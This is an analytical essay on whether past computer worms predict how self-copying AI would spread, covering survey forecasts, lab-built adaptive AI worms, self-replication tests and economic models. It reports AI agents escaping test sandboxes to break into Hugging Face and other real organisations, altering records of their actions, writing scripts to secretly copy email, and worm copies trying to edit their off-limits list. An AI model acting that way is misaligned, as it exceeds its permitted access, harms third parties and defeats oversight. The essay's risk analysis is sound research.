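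The upper limits on financial losses are also firmer than those on harm to people. Calculations based on output assume that computers are down for days or weeks and that power, water and food keep coming. Eling, in *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks*, warns of disruptions that set off a chain reaction across the economy. Staff need electricity to restore computers, and grid operators need computers to manage its supply. If both failed together, recovery could take much longer than it did at Maersk, which could still buy new machines and plug them in.

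## What AI systems have so far shown of spreading and attacking on their own

AI could help people write worms, though the evidence for this consists mostly of forecasts. It could also run inside a worm and choose each attack. Researchers have built a working worm of this kind, but only inside a closed test network. Finally, AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves, for example by running commands on a computer, could spread beyond the limits their operators set. Agents have broken into real companies' systems, but none is known to have copied itself there.

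### AI that helps people write worms

Halstead and Righetti also asked their survey respondents how much the danger would grow if AI made elite exploits less scarce. Respondents had to imagine a study at the end of 2025 in which the best AI models enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone for three months, to write an elite exploit. They also had to assume that the models had no safeguards against misuse and that anyone could download them.

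Under these conditions, the experts' median estimate of the chance of a $10 billion data-damaging worm in 2026 rose from about 12% to 41%, and the forecasters' median rose from 5% to 15%.

The higher figures apply only if AI gives hackers this ability. For someone who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance of that, the experts' two figures combine to about 15%, not 41%.

Respondents also estimated the total damage from all such worms in a year. The median expert's estimate rose from $15 billion to $67 billion, and the median forecaster's from $10 billion to $33 billion. Halstead and Righetti find even the starting estimates implausible. WannaCry and NotPetya together cost about $11 billion, an average of roughly $0.65 billion a year since 2009. Small chances of enormous losses explain part of the gap. The median expert gave a 0.095% chance of losses between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, which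 alone adds $1 billion to $10 billion to the expected yearly damage. Halstead and Righetti trust their own model more, in which the AI advance adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

The survey was small. The first round, in July and August 2025, had 13 forecasters and eight experts, two of whom answered only a shorter version. The second, in December 2025 and January 2026, had 13 forecasters and four experts. The 41% and 15% come from the first round, and the 41% could have moved a lot if one or two experts had changed their minds. Halstead and Righetti chose experts who were easy to reach, and some of them had commented on drafts of the study. The respondents couldn't discuss their answers with each other, and nobody can score their forecasts because the study they were asked about is hypothetical.

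AI has improved a lot since then. The median expert expected AI to reach the imagined level in 2031, and the median forecaster expected it in 2029. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic previewed a model called Claude Mythos, which produced 181 working exploits for a set of Firefox flaws. An earlier Claude model had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic also reported that Mythos wrote demonstration exploits for 18 of 21 recent flaws in the core of Windows, the first within 31 minutes of the patch's release. WannaCry appeared about two months after the patch for its flaw.

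These results don't show that Mythos can write another EternalBlue. Flaws in the core of an operating system often help only an attacker who is already on the machine. Halstead and Righetti say the strongest exploits Anthropic reported have many but not all of the features of an elite one. They think the level in their survey had not been reached, because nobody had publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards. But they now consider the 2029 and 2031 forecasts conservative and can't rule out that a freely downloadable model as good as Mythos would reach that level.

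Most respondents thought companies could lower the risk by keeping such a model on their own servers with safeguards, or by giving trusted defenders access four months before everyone else. Several doubted that four months would be enough, because defenders would have so many flaws to fix.

### A worm that works out its own attacks

WannaCry and NotPetya used attack methods written in advance. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, a June 2026 preprint by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, describes a worm that uses an AI model to plan a different attack for each machine. The model is open-weight, meaning its developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can run such a model on their own hardware, so no company can cut off the worm's access to it.

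The researchers released the worm 15 times in an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, including Linux and Windows computers and smart devices, and left it alone for seven days each time. On average it gained full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62% of the network. Some copies were seven generations removed from the original.

Across all the runs, only about one in three of the worm's 954 attempts to infect a machine produced a new copy. The worm identified the machine's weakness in 82% of attempts, took control in 44% of those cases, and installed a working copy in 88% of the cases where it had control. The model usually chose the right approach but made mistakes in the code. The worm still spread widely because other copies kept trying the machines where earlier attempts had failed.

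The worm could also use information newer than its model. Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The researchers let the worm look up public descriptions of recent flaws, and it took full control in 41 of 67 attempts on these machines. Several times, it rewrote parts of its own code after an attack or an attempt to copy itself failed. The researchers had expected that they couldn't trust software on the infected machines to contain the worm, so they enforced the limits from outside those machines.

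A single patch would do much less against a worm like this than it did against earlier ones. WannaCry threatened computers with one particular flaw, while an adaptive worm threatens any machine with a weakness it can find and use. Guan and colleagues argue that attackers have so far had to choose between tailoring an attack to one victim, which is slow and expensive, and using a worm that can exploit only a few flaws. The worm in their study tailors its attacks automatically. But most of the weaknesses in the test were old flaws, poor settings or weak passwords, so an organisation that fixed all of those would still be much safer.

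The test was easier than a real network in several ways:

- Every machine had at least one weakness that the researchers had put there. The worm needed about three attempts per new copy. If only one machine in ten had been vulnerable, and the worm had tried just as hard on the rest, it would have needed about 31.
- None of the machines ran antivirus or other defensive software.
- The researchers gave the worm ready-made tools for copying itself, because the model kept making mistakes when it tried to do this unaided.
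- In the main runs the model ran on a shared set of processors outside the test network, so the worm didn't have to install it. In a separate test with the right hardware, the worm installed both itself and the model in 22 of 32 attempts.

The worm was also weaker than a criminal's version might be, because the researchers left out anything that would help it hide and used a fairly small model from 2025.

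The worm was also very slow, taking a week to reach about 20 machines, while Slammer reached most of its 75,000 in ten minutes. Guan and colleagues say a real worm could be even slower, because it might have to wait for processing power. The worm's model needs a graphics processor (GPU) with 80 gigabytes of memory, so copies on ordinary machines have to send their queries to a machine that has one. Millions of GPUs of this class have shipped, so a large company may well own some, but most small offices probably don't.

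The preprint was still under peer review, and reactions to it varied. In *Import AI 467*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that self-sustaining AI viruses "are here". In *Autonomous AI worms mark a new era of adaptive cyberattacks*, Cheek (2026) called the worm a confirmation rather than a breakthrough. In *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, Page (2026) reported that some experts saw no reason to panic. According to Mogensen (2026), in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*, the researchers hoped their prototype would help people prepare. They withheld much of the design and told the Canadian government about the threat before publishing.

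### What gets copied when an AI copies itself

To copy itself in full, an AI system has to install its own weights on another machine and get them running. In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on the skills this takes. Their 86 tasks covered obtaining money and computing power, stealing a model's weights, installing a copy, and keeping it running. None of the models posed a credible threat of copying itself, but they succeeded at many of the separate steps and were improving rapidly.

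Researchers have since tested whether models can do several of the steps in a row. Palisade Research's 2026 study *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* required an agent to break into another machine and set up a working copy there. Anthropic researchers tested whether a model could spread through eight simulated Android devices, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. In the table, the strongest results came from models that installed a different, weaker model.

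| Test | Model that did the work | Model it installed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guan and colleagues | a small open-weight model | the same model | 22 of 32 attempts |
| Palisade Research | Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | the same model | 33% of attempts |
| Palisade Research | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (open-weight) | the same model | 6% to 19% of attempts |
| Palisade Research | Claude Opus 4.6 | a Qwen model | 81% of attempts |
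| Palisade Research | GPT-5.4 | a Qwen model | 33% of attempts |
| Anthropic, as told by Tom's Hardware | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B | 39 of 40 devices |

Claude and GPT models can't copy themselves in this way without first stealing their weights from their developers' servers. In the Palisade test, Claude could only start a chain of Qwen copies, and each later step would depend on Qwen's lower success rate. At 33%, a copy needs about three attempts on average to produce another, so the chain would die out if each copy got only one or two attempts.

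The Palisade test was also easier than a real attack. The blog Live in the Future points out that the researchers told the agents to replicate, and that the targets had known weaknesses and suitable GPUs.

Anthropic's test had a different limitation. GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server throughout because, at more than a terabyte, it was far too large for the devices it was attacking. No other open-weight model in the test could complete the whole process without GLM-5.2's help, though smaller models could get an AI model running on eight of nine kinds of hardware.

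The researchers also split a mid-sized model across 15 cheap TV boxes, which together produced 0.39 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of one). At that speed, a 1,000-token reply would take about 43 minutes. A worm that carries its own model also has to move a lot of data. A four-gigabyte model is about ten million times the size of Slammer, and TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* reports that anyone watching the network could notice transfers this large.

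Anthropic said in October 2026 that small models might be able to copy themselves between smart devices by the end of the year. The researchers said their estimates of how far and how fast such a worm could spread were rough, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Devices*. They based the estimates on one type of device and one earlier botnet, which infected more than two million devices at its peak. Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois said nobody had independently verified the work. He thought people using AI to improve their hacking were the bigger threat for now. Joshua Saxe, who led work on AI security at Meta, was more worried, saying in Formosa Deportiva's *What are self-replicating AI worms, and why is Anthropic worried about them?* that security staff aren't taking such risks seriously enough.

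### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had given them cybersecurity problems to solve in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the Internet. The agents got out of that environment and looked for the answers to the problems.

The agents had access to Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July, about two and a half days, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that they ran code on dozens of servers and gained full control of one. They also obtained some private data and login details. OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data or interrupt the service, and described the agents' actions as an unintended result of trying to solve the test.

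Unusually many agents were involved. *Повеќе од 1.200 AI агенти создадоа тајна соба за разговор*, a Macedonian news report from Denar.mk, says 1,206 agents meant to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 joined the operation. Some then tried to alter the records of what they had done.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI noticed unusual activity only on 19 July, six days after the break-in had ended, so its own monitoring can't have stopped it. On 21 July, OpenAI said publicly that its agents were responsible.

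Press accounts describe stolen data and commands run on other people's servers, but not a model installing itself there. OpenAI itself had started the hundreds of agents, so their number isn't evidence of self-copying. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the agents also took over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. If so, they had access to a lot of processing power, but that isn't the same as copying themselves.

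### Three break-ins that Anthropic found afterwards

The OpenAI disclosure led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. The instructions described the tests as simulations with no Internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the test environment.

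Claude Opus 4.7 caused the most serious breach. It attacked the same company in four runs, and it reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In each run it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but this didn't make it stop.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before the registry's automatic checks removed it. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used login details stolen from that system to get further into the company's systems. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the package spread from the 15 systems to others, as Shai-Hulud did. Early in the run, the model reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the Internet was real, but then concluded that it was in a simulation.

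The third model, an internal prototype, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped by itself after concluding that the target was real. Anthropic says this may be a sign that newer models behave better, but that three incidents under different conditions can't establish it.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't detected anything. Anthropic says none of the models copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) notes another difference from the OpenAI case, in which the agents had used a zero-day to get online. In both cases, though, the companies were testing models without the safeguards they add to public versions.

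In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident and said it had then searched about 481 million transcripts without finding another as serious. It used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. The search found the four known cases again, which is some evidence that it worked, but it could have missed cases of a different kind.

### Later incidents

In October 2026, about 40 agents run by the research company Trajectory Labs probed the live website of Epoch AI, which publishes tests of AI systems. Trajectory Labs had given them an impossible task and told them never to give up, according to AndreyEx's Russian account, *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some of the agents returned to the real one. The instructions probably explain much of this persistence, but nobody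 had told the agents to attack the site.

On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that another of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them, Hindustan Times reports.

Chris Inglis, a former US National Cyber Director, said in the Formosa Deportiva article that recent "breakout events" had settled whether AI worms are plausible. The break-ins show that agents can attack real systems without anyone telling them to. But the evidence that AI can copy itself from machine to machine comes from laboratory tests in which researchers gave it that task.

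People have also started to suspect AI when ordinary systems fail. In November, after disruptions at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase, the US homeland security secretary said a contact thought superintelligent AI might be responsible. The secretary said he was 98% certain the failures were not cyberattacks. According to IBTimes UK, the aviation agency traced its problem to a router installation, JPMorgan to a software bug and Microsoft to a lack of network capacity.

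## Whether the record of worms supports optimism about self-copying AI

The argument for optimism has three premises:

1. Worms are the closest precedent for software that copies itself outside its makers' control.
2. No worm came near threatening civilisation.
3. The things that limited the damage from worms would also limit self-copying AI.

Several people hold parts of this view. Rohlf calls worms "prior art" for AI replication. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, calls computer viruses "the closest analogue to feral AIs", meaning AI systems that reproduce without human control. He adds that attackers and defenders have competed for decades without a true catastrophe. *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026), a post about AI agents that could spread by copying a few text files, also compares the agents to viruses and concludes that these agents are unlikely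 to threaten humanity's existence.

### How close the precedent is

People who fear self-copying AI use the comparison too. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, wrote in *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication and adaptation* (2024) that such a system would copy itself between computers "like a particularly intelligent virus". The two sides disagree mostly about how much difference the intelligence would make.

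Human intruders are a second precedent for self-copying AI. They can't copy themselves, but they pursue goals, study a network and change their methods when something fails. Self-copying AI could do all of this and also multiply like a worm.

The damage done by human intruders has also been limited so far. A July 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe, summarised on GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page, considers whether AI could enable a catastrophic attack on the US power grid, one that would black out about 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times the disruption caused by the worst recorded cyberattack on a grid, which was therefore equivalent to about 70,000 people losing power for a day. But skilled intruders are scarce and police can arrest them, while a program that could do their work and copy itself would soon become common.

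No worm has come near threatening civilisation, although 38 years is too short a record to rule out rare catastrophes. But damage far too small to threaten civilisation can still be unacceptable. Halstead and Righetti note that a California law on AI safety sets its threshold for catastrophic harm at $1 billion, while OpenAI tracks AI abilities that could cause more than $100 billion in damage. NotPetya passed the California threshold, and a worst-case worm in 2017 might have reached OpenAI's. So there can be good reason to worry about self-copying AI even though worms never endangered civilisation.

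### Two meanings of having no aims

A common objection to the optimists is that worms did limited harm because they had no aims of their own. This could mean that worms pursued no goal or that they couldn't adapt. *Personality Self-Replicators* makes both claims, describing viruses as lacking "agency and adaptability". The two claims are worth separating because the evidence for each is different.

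Stuxnet and NotPetya are the best test of whether a goal makes a worm more dangerous, because their makers wrote them to serve one, though the programs had no goals of their own. Stuxnet broke perhaps 1,000 centrifuges, and NotPetya cost about $10 billion. A clear aim therefore doesn't by itself lead to unlimited damage.

But both aims were narrow, a single plant and a single country, which helped to limit the damage. These cases are weak evidence about a program whose goal is to destroy as much as it can or to gain control of as many machines as it can.

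Conficker is the best test of adaptability because its creators kept changing it to reach more machines and evade defenders. It infected far more computers than Slammer, WannaCry or NotPetya. These changes probably helped, although many owners were also slow to install the patch.

Conficker's creators had to adapt it themselves. They needed weeks to write each version and eventually gave up. A program that could adapt by itself might do so faster and wouldn't depend on its creators staying interested. Halstead and Righetti exclude worms that can change their own code after release from their risk model, so their range of $10 billion to $150 billion for a worm released today doesn't cover such a program.

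### Slammer with a goal, and WannaCry with new ways in

Suppose Slammer had had the goal of doing as much damage as possible, but still had only one exploit. It could have erased disks, or waited until an outage would do the most harm. But it could still have infected only about 75,000 machines, and networks could have shut it out by blocking one port. If each infection had cost $15,000, about as much as a NotPetya infection, the total would have been about $1.1 billion. Database servers matter more than ordinary office computers, so the total might have been several times higher.

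Suppose WannaCry could have found new ways into computers but had no goal beyond copying itself. (It would have needed at least that goal, because a program needs some measure of success to determine whether a new method works.) It would still have encrypted files on the computers it infected, because its code did that. Microsoft's patch would have closed only one of its ways in. At the $2,800 per machine assumed in the Bashe scenarios, the loss would have been $56 billion if it had reached 1% of the world's 2 billion computers, and $560 billion if it had reached 10%.

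A worm's ability to adapt therefore affects the financial loss more than a destructive goal does. Reaching 1% of computers would have multiplied WannaCry's infections by almost 90, while a destructive goal would probably have raised Slammer's cost per machine by much less. These figures assume that the worm finds new ways in faster than people can disconnect their machines, which may overstate its ability.

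Having a goal matters more for causing damage that could threaten a whole society. The adaptive WannaCry would treat a power company and a spare laptop alike, and nothing would lead it to interfere when staff restored a server. A program with the goal of doing lasting harm could target backups, electricity and the people doing the repairs at once.

It would also need to adapt, because each of those targets is different. Stuxnet's developers spent years learning about a single plant. Halstead and Righetti point out that attacks on critical infrastructure take much broader skills than writing a worm. Damage on that scale would therefore probably require both a goal and the ability to adapt, and no worm so far has had both.

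An attacker could easily add a goal to a program that can already adapt. In *Adaptive Agentic Worms Are Here* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger Derelict notes that the only goal of the AI worm built by Guan and colleagues was to copy itself, but that a criminal could instruct a similar worm to steal money or prefer certain kinds of victim. One commenter doubted that such a worm would do much more damage than ordinary attacks, because it would mostly hit the organisations with the weakest security. That is a reasonable guess about early versions, which would compete with ransomware gangs for the same victims.

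### Which limits would still hold

An adaptive program, like any worm, could infect only vulnerable machines, but far more machines would be vulnerable to it, and patching would reduce their number much more slowly. Suppose there are 20 common weaknesses and each machine independently has a 5% chance of having each one. A worm that uses one weakness can infect 5% of machines, and a patch that everyone installs brings this to zero. A worm that can use all 20 can infect 64% of machines (1 − 0.95²⁰), and the same patch lowers this only to 62%. In reality, weaknesses cluster on badly maintained machines, so the share would be lower than 64%, but patching one weakness would still make little difference.

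The scarcity of elite exploits would be much less of an obstacle to an adaptive program, which can get in with old flaws, weak passwords and stolen keys. AI models are also getting better at writing exploits. In 2024 Rohlf thought AI replication was extremely unlikely in the short to medium term, partly because no model could then find and exploit flaws well enough. That reason no longer holds, because models have improved. He also argued that an attacker usually can't study a remote system closely enough to write a reliable exploit for it. This still seems right, and it is a reason to expect an adaptive worm to spread more slowly than one with a ready-made exploit like EternalBlue.

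Lucky accidents would probably stop fewer outbreaks of self-copying AI. Every copy of WannaCry had the same kill switch, so one researcher could stop nearly all of them. An adaptive program may be able to correct its mistakes, and its copies may come to differ from each other. It may also remove limits its makers intended. Derelict reports that copies of the worm in Guan and colleagues' test tried to edit a list of off-limits machines. The attempt failed because the researchers had protected the list, but a program could edit a kill switch stored in its own files. However, AI models make many mistakes, and a line of copies dies out if too many of them fail.

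It is harder to judge how much optimism the restraint of worms' makers supports. Fear of prosecution may have held back Conficker's makers, but a program can't be deterred that way. As Rohlf puts it, "There is no cost you can extract from a large vector of numbers." The police can still deter people from building or releasing such a program, but deterrence would not help if a system escaped by accident.

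States have avoided destructive worms partly because they fear retaliation and damage to their allies. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) argues that states still have strong reasons to build AI agents that plan and carry out cyberattacks autonomously. A state could coerce another country by threatening its electricity, fuel and water. An automatic system could also retaliate after an attack had cut off a country's leaders, which might appeal to smaller states that can't afford nuclear weapons. Dubber and Lazar expect these incentives to push states to use the agents before fully testing them.

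They found no public evidence that anyone had used such an agent, and described the agents' ability to choose their own actions as the weakest part of the technology. A state that wants to deter others also has good reason to keep control of its weapon. But a weapon built to threaten power and water supplies would have a much broader aim than Stuxnet or NotPetya, so an accident with it could be much worse.

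### How quickly people would have to clean up

Against an adaptive worm, owners have to keep removing copies, because the worm can return to a cleaned machine through another weakness. A simple way to model this is to add clean-up to the logistic equation:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) − cN

Here c is the share of infected machines that owners clean each day, time is in days, and the other letters mean the same as before. If c is at least r, the worm dies out. Otherwise the number of infected machines settles at K(1 − c/r).

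In the test by Guan and colleagues, the worm reached about 20 of 33 machines in a week. If its growth followed the logistic curve, r was roughly 0.5 a day, so each copy at first made a new one about every two days. Every machine in that network was vulnerable. If only one in ten had been, r might have been about 0.05, or one new copy every 20 days. The table gives the share of vulnerable machines that would be infected in the long run.

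| Average time until an infected machine is clean | One new copy every 2 days | One new copy every 20 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | the worm dies out | the worm dies out |
| 10 days | 80% | the worm dies out |
| 30 days | 93% | 33% |
| 1 year | 99% | 95% |

Organisations that found and removed infections within a day would therefore stop a worm this slow. But Conficker's victims took much longer, and among owners like them, an adaptive worm could survive indefinitely while spreading very slowly.

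The model assumes that all owners respond equally quickly and learn nothing from being infected. Both assumptions are wrong. People would improve their security after an outbreak, which would lower the numbers in the table, but a small group of careless owners could keep the worm spreading after everyone else had removed it.

Malware is hard to eliminate completely, even when the police are involved. *Personality Self-Replicators* gives the example of Emotet. Authorities from eight countries seized its servers and made arrests in 2021, but it was spreading again within a year. Self-copying AI would probably be at least as hard to remove. That alone wouldn't make it catastrophic, since Conficker survived for years while doing very little.

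### The dispute over scarce hardware

The need for computing power also limits self-copying AI, though it hardly affected worms. Slammer could run on any machine it could infect, while the most capable AI models need many expensive processors. Optimists see this as one of their best arguments.

Segerie thought that an AI system could get around this limit by earning money. If renting a suitable processor costs $1 an hour, a system that reliably earns more than that can pay its own rent and save up for another copy. Suppose it earns $1.20 an hour, and starting a copy takes $24, enough for the first day's rent. It would save 20 cents an hour and could start a copy every five days. He expected the number of copies to level off eventually, but thought it might be too late by then to remove them all.

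He thought people could no longer stop a system that could cover its own costs, copy itself and adapt to avoid detection. Even if every cloud provider restarted its machines, people could download the system's weights again, and it could spread again if it survived in just one place. He put the chance that it would lead to an irreversible, gradual loss of human control at 60%. He expected the first versions to be much less capable and thought people might be able to stop them.

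The AI researcher Richard Ngo disagreed in a reply to the post. He argued that such systems would have to operate at the edges of society while people tried to find them and shut them down. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies' models, with far less computing power. If they grew large enough to spend serious money, they would have to deceive the police and anyone else who might investigate. Ngo thought a superintelligent system could do all this, but one with roughly human abilities probably couldn't.

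Another commenter on Segerie's post objected that companies could run the same kind of AI for profit, and competition would push down the price of its work until it barely covered the cost of the hardware. In the example above, the $1.20 an hour would fall towards $1, and the system could no longer save up for new copies.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, was less reassuring in its 2024 account of "rogue replication". It found no decisive barrier to AI agents multiplying on a large scale outside human control, and estimated that the agents could earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5% of one kind of email fraud. They might then buy gaming graphics cards, or use shell companies to get better processors, and spread them over many hidden sites. This is a better reply to the point about paying for hardware than to Ngo's point about keeping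 up, because even a large hidden network could have far less computing power than a leading AI company.

A program that steals computing power doesn't have to earn anything, so it could still spread if the price of AI work fell to almost nothing, while defenders would have to pay for their own computing. But theft is harder where the hardware is most valuable, because the owner of a processor that earns money every hour has a good reason to notice when someone else is using it, and can shut the machine down and reinstall its software.

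Smaller models can run on an ordinary computer with a good graphics card, and some can run on a phone. The owners of these devices are much less likely to notice a copy running. Small models are far weaker than the best ones, although they improve every year. The hardware limit therefore seems likely to keep the strongest models from spreading widely, but it probably wouldn't prevent a worm that uses a weak one.

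Some agents can copy themselves without copying a model. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes agents built with OpenClaw, free software that sends requests to a model running elsewhere. Only about 50 kilobytes of text distinguish one agent from another, so an agent can copy itself in about a second. Relying on a remote model also gives defenders another way to stop the agent, because the company that runs the model can refuse its requests. But the agent could switch to another company, or to an open-weight model that nobody can withdraw.

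### Whether defenders will have stronger AI

Optimists also expect defenders to have better AI than a rogue program would. Rohlf predicted that AI would help defenders a great deal and attackers only slightly. Defenders now have to find every flaw while an attacker needs only one, so tools that automatically find and fix flaws could remove much of the attacker's advantage. The best models also belong to large companies that can run many more copies than a thief could. If defenders use the strongest model to attack their own system and then fix the flaws it finds, a weaker model should have trouble breaking in.

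This argument is strong for organisations that use such tools. But finding flaws only helps if someone installs the fixes, and many organisations, like the NHS trusts that WannaCry infected, don't install even free patches in time. One commenter on *Adaptive Agentic Worms Are Here* guessed, without giving data, that a worm with a library of known exploits could get into about half of American organisations. Even a much smaller share would give an adaptive worm plenty of targets.

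Well-defended organisations will probably fare much better than the rest. A worm that used a small model would have trouble getting into a leading AI company or a large bank, but could spread among small firms, hospitals and home computers. It could do a lot of damage there, perhaps as much as the worst worms of the past, without getting much closer to controlling anything essential. That supports optimism that civilisation would survive, but much less optimism about how much damage worms would do. It also assumes that defenders can use the strongest models, which may not happen quickly if companies or governments restrict them.

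Ngo thought that people should worry more about the models that companies deploy on purpose. Millions of copies may soon do sensitive work, including research on better AI, and some could have goals that nobody intended. Such a model wouldn't need to find hardware or break in from outside, because its developer would already have given it computing power and access. Worms are a poor precedent for that danger because their makers had to get them into other people's systems without permission, and the limits that held worms back would do little to restrain a system that people had chosen to trust.

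### Whether copying would breed worse programs

Segerie argues partly from natural selection. Among many copies that differ slightly, those that best avoid deletion will survive and make more copies. Over time, he says, this would favour self-preservation and greater ability, even if nobody designed the system to seek either.

Boudry accepts that this could happen, but only if people let AI systems reproduce without supervision. In *The Selfish Machine*, a paper he wrote with the philosopher Simon Friederich, he compares today's AI systems to domesticated animals. Companies choose which models to keep, and they mostly choose helpful and obedient ones. A critic could reply that farmers breed cows for milk, while companies breed AI for intelligence, and intelligence may make AI harder to control. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming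 harder to control.

Chess programs are a weak comparison, because they can only make moves on a board. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face had access to tools and networks, and they exceeded their limits without any history of natural selection. Boudry makes a stronger argument when he says that selection hasn't yet favoured escape, since developers retrain models that misbehave.

Boudry also thinks that AI systems will probably go feral at some point, by accident or deliberate release, and that they would then be very hard to remove. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, whose paper he discusses, compare imperfect attempts at control to antibiotics, which kill the weakest bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. Boudry agrees, but expects a long contest like the one between malware and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently. He notes that parasites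 rarely wipe out their hosts. He admits that humans drove several large animal species to extinction, but says that feral AI would have to compete with obedient AI, whereas those animals had no comparable defence. His conclusion therefore depends on the same assumption about strong AI defence.

Blind selection would also take time. Boudry thinks that a drive for dominance that nobody programmed in would need thousands of generations to evolve. In the test by Guan and colleagues, the most distant copies after a week were seven generations from the original. At that pace, a thousand generations would take almost three years. An agent that can edit its own instructions might change much faster, because it could make useful changes on purpose. But as *Personality Self-Replicators* notes, the underlying model would still limit how capable such agents could become.
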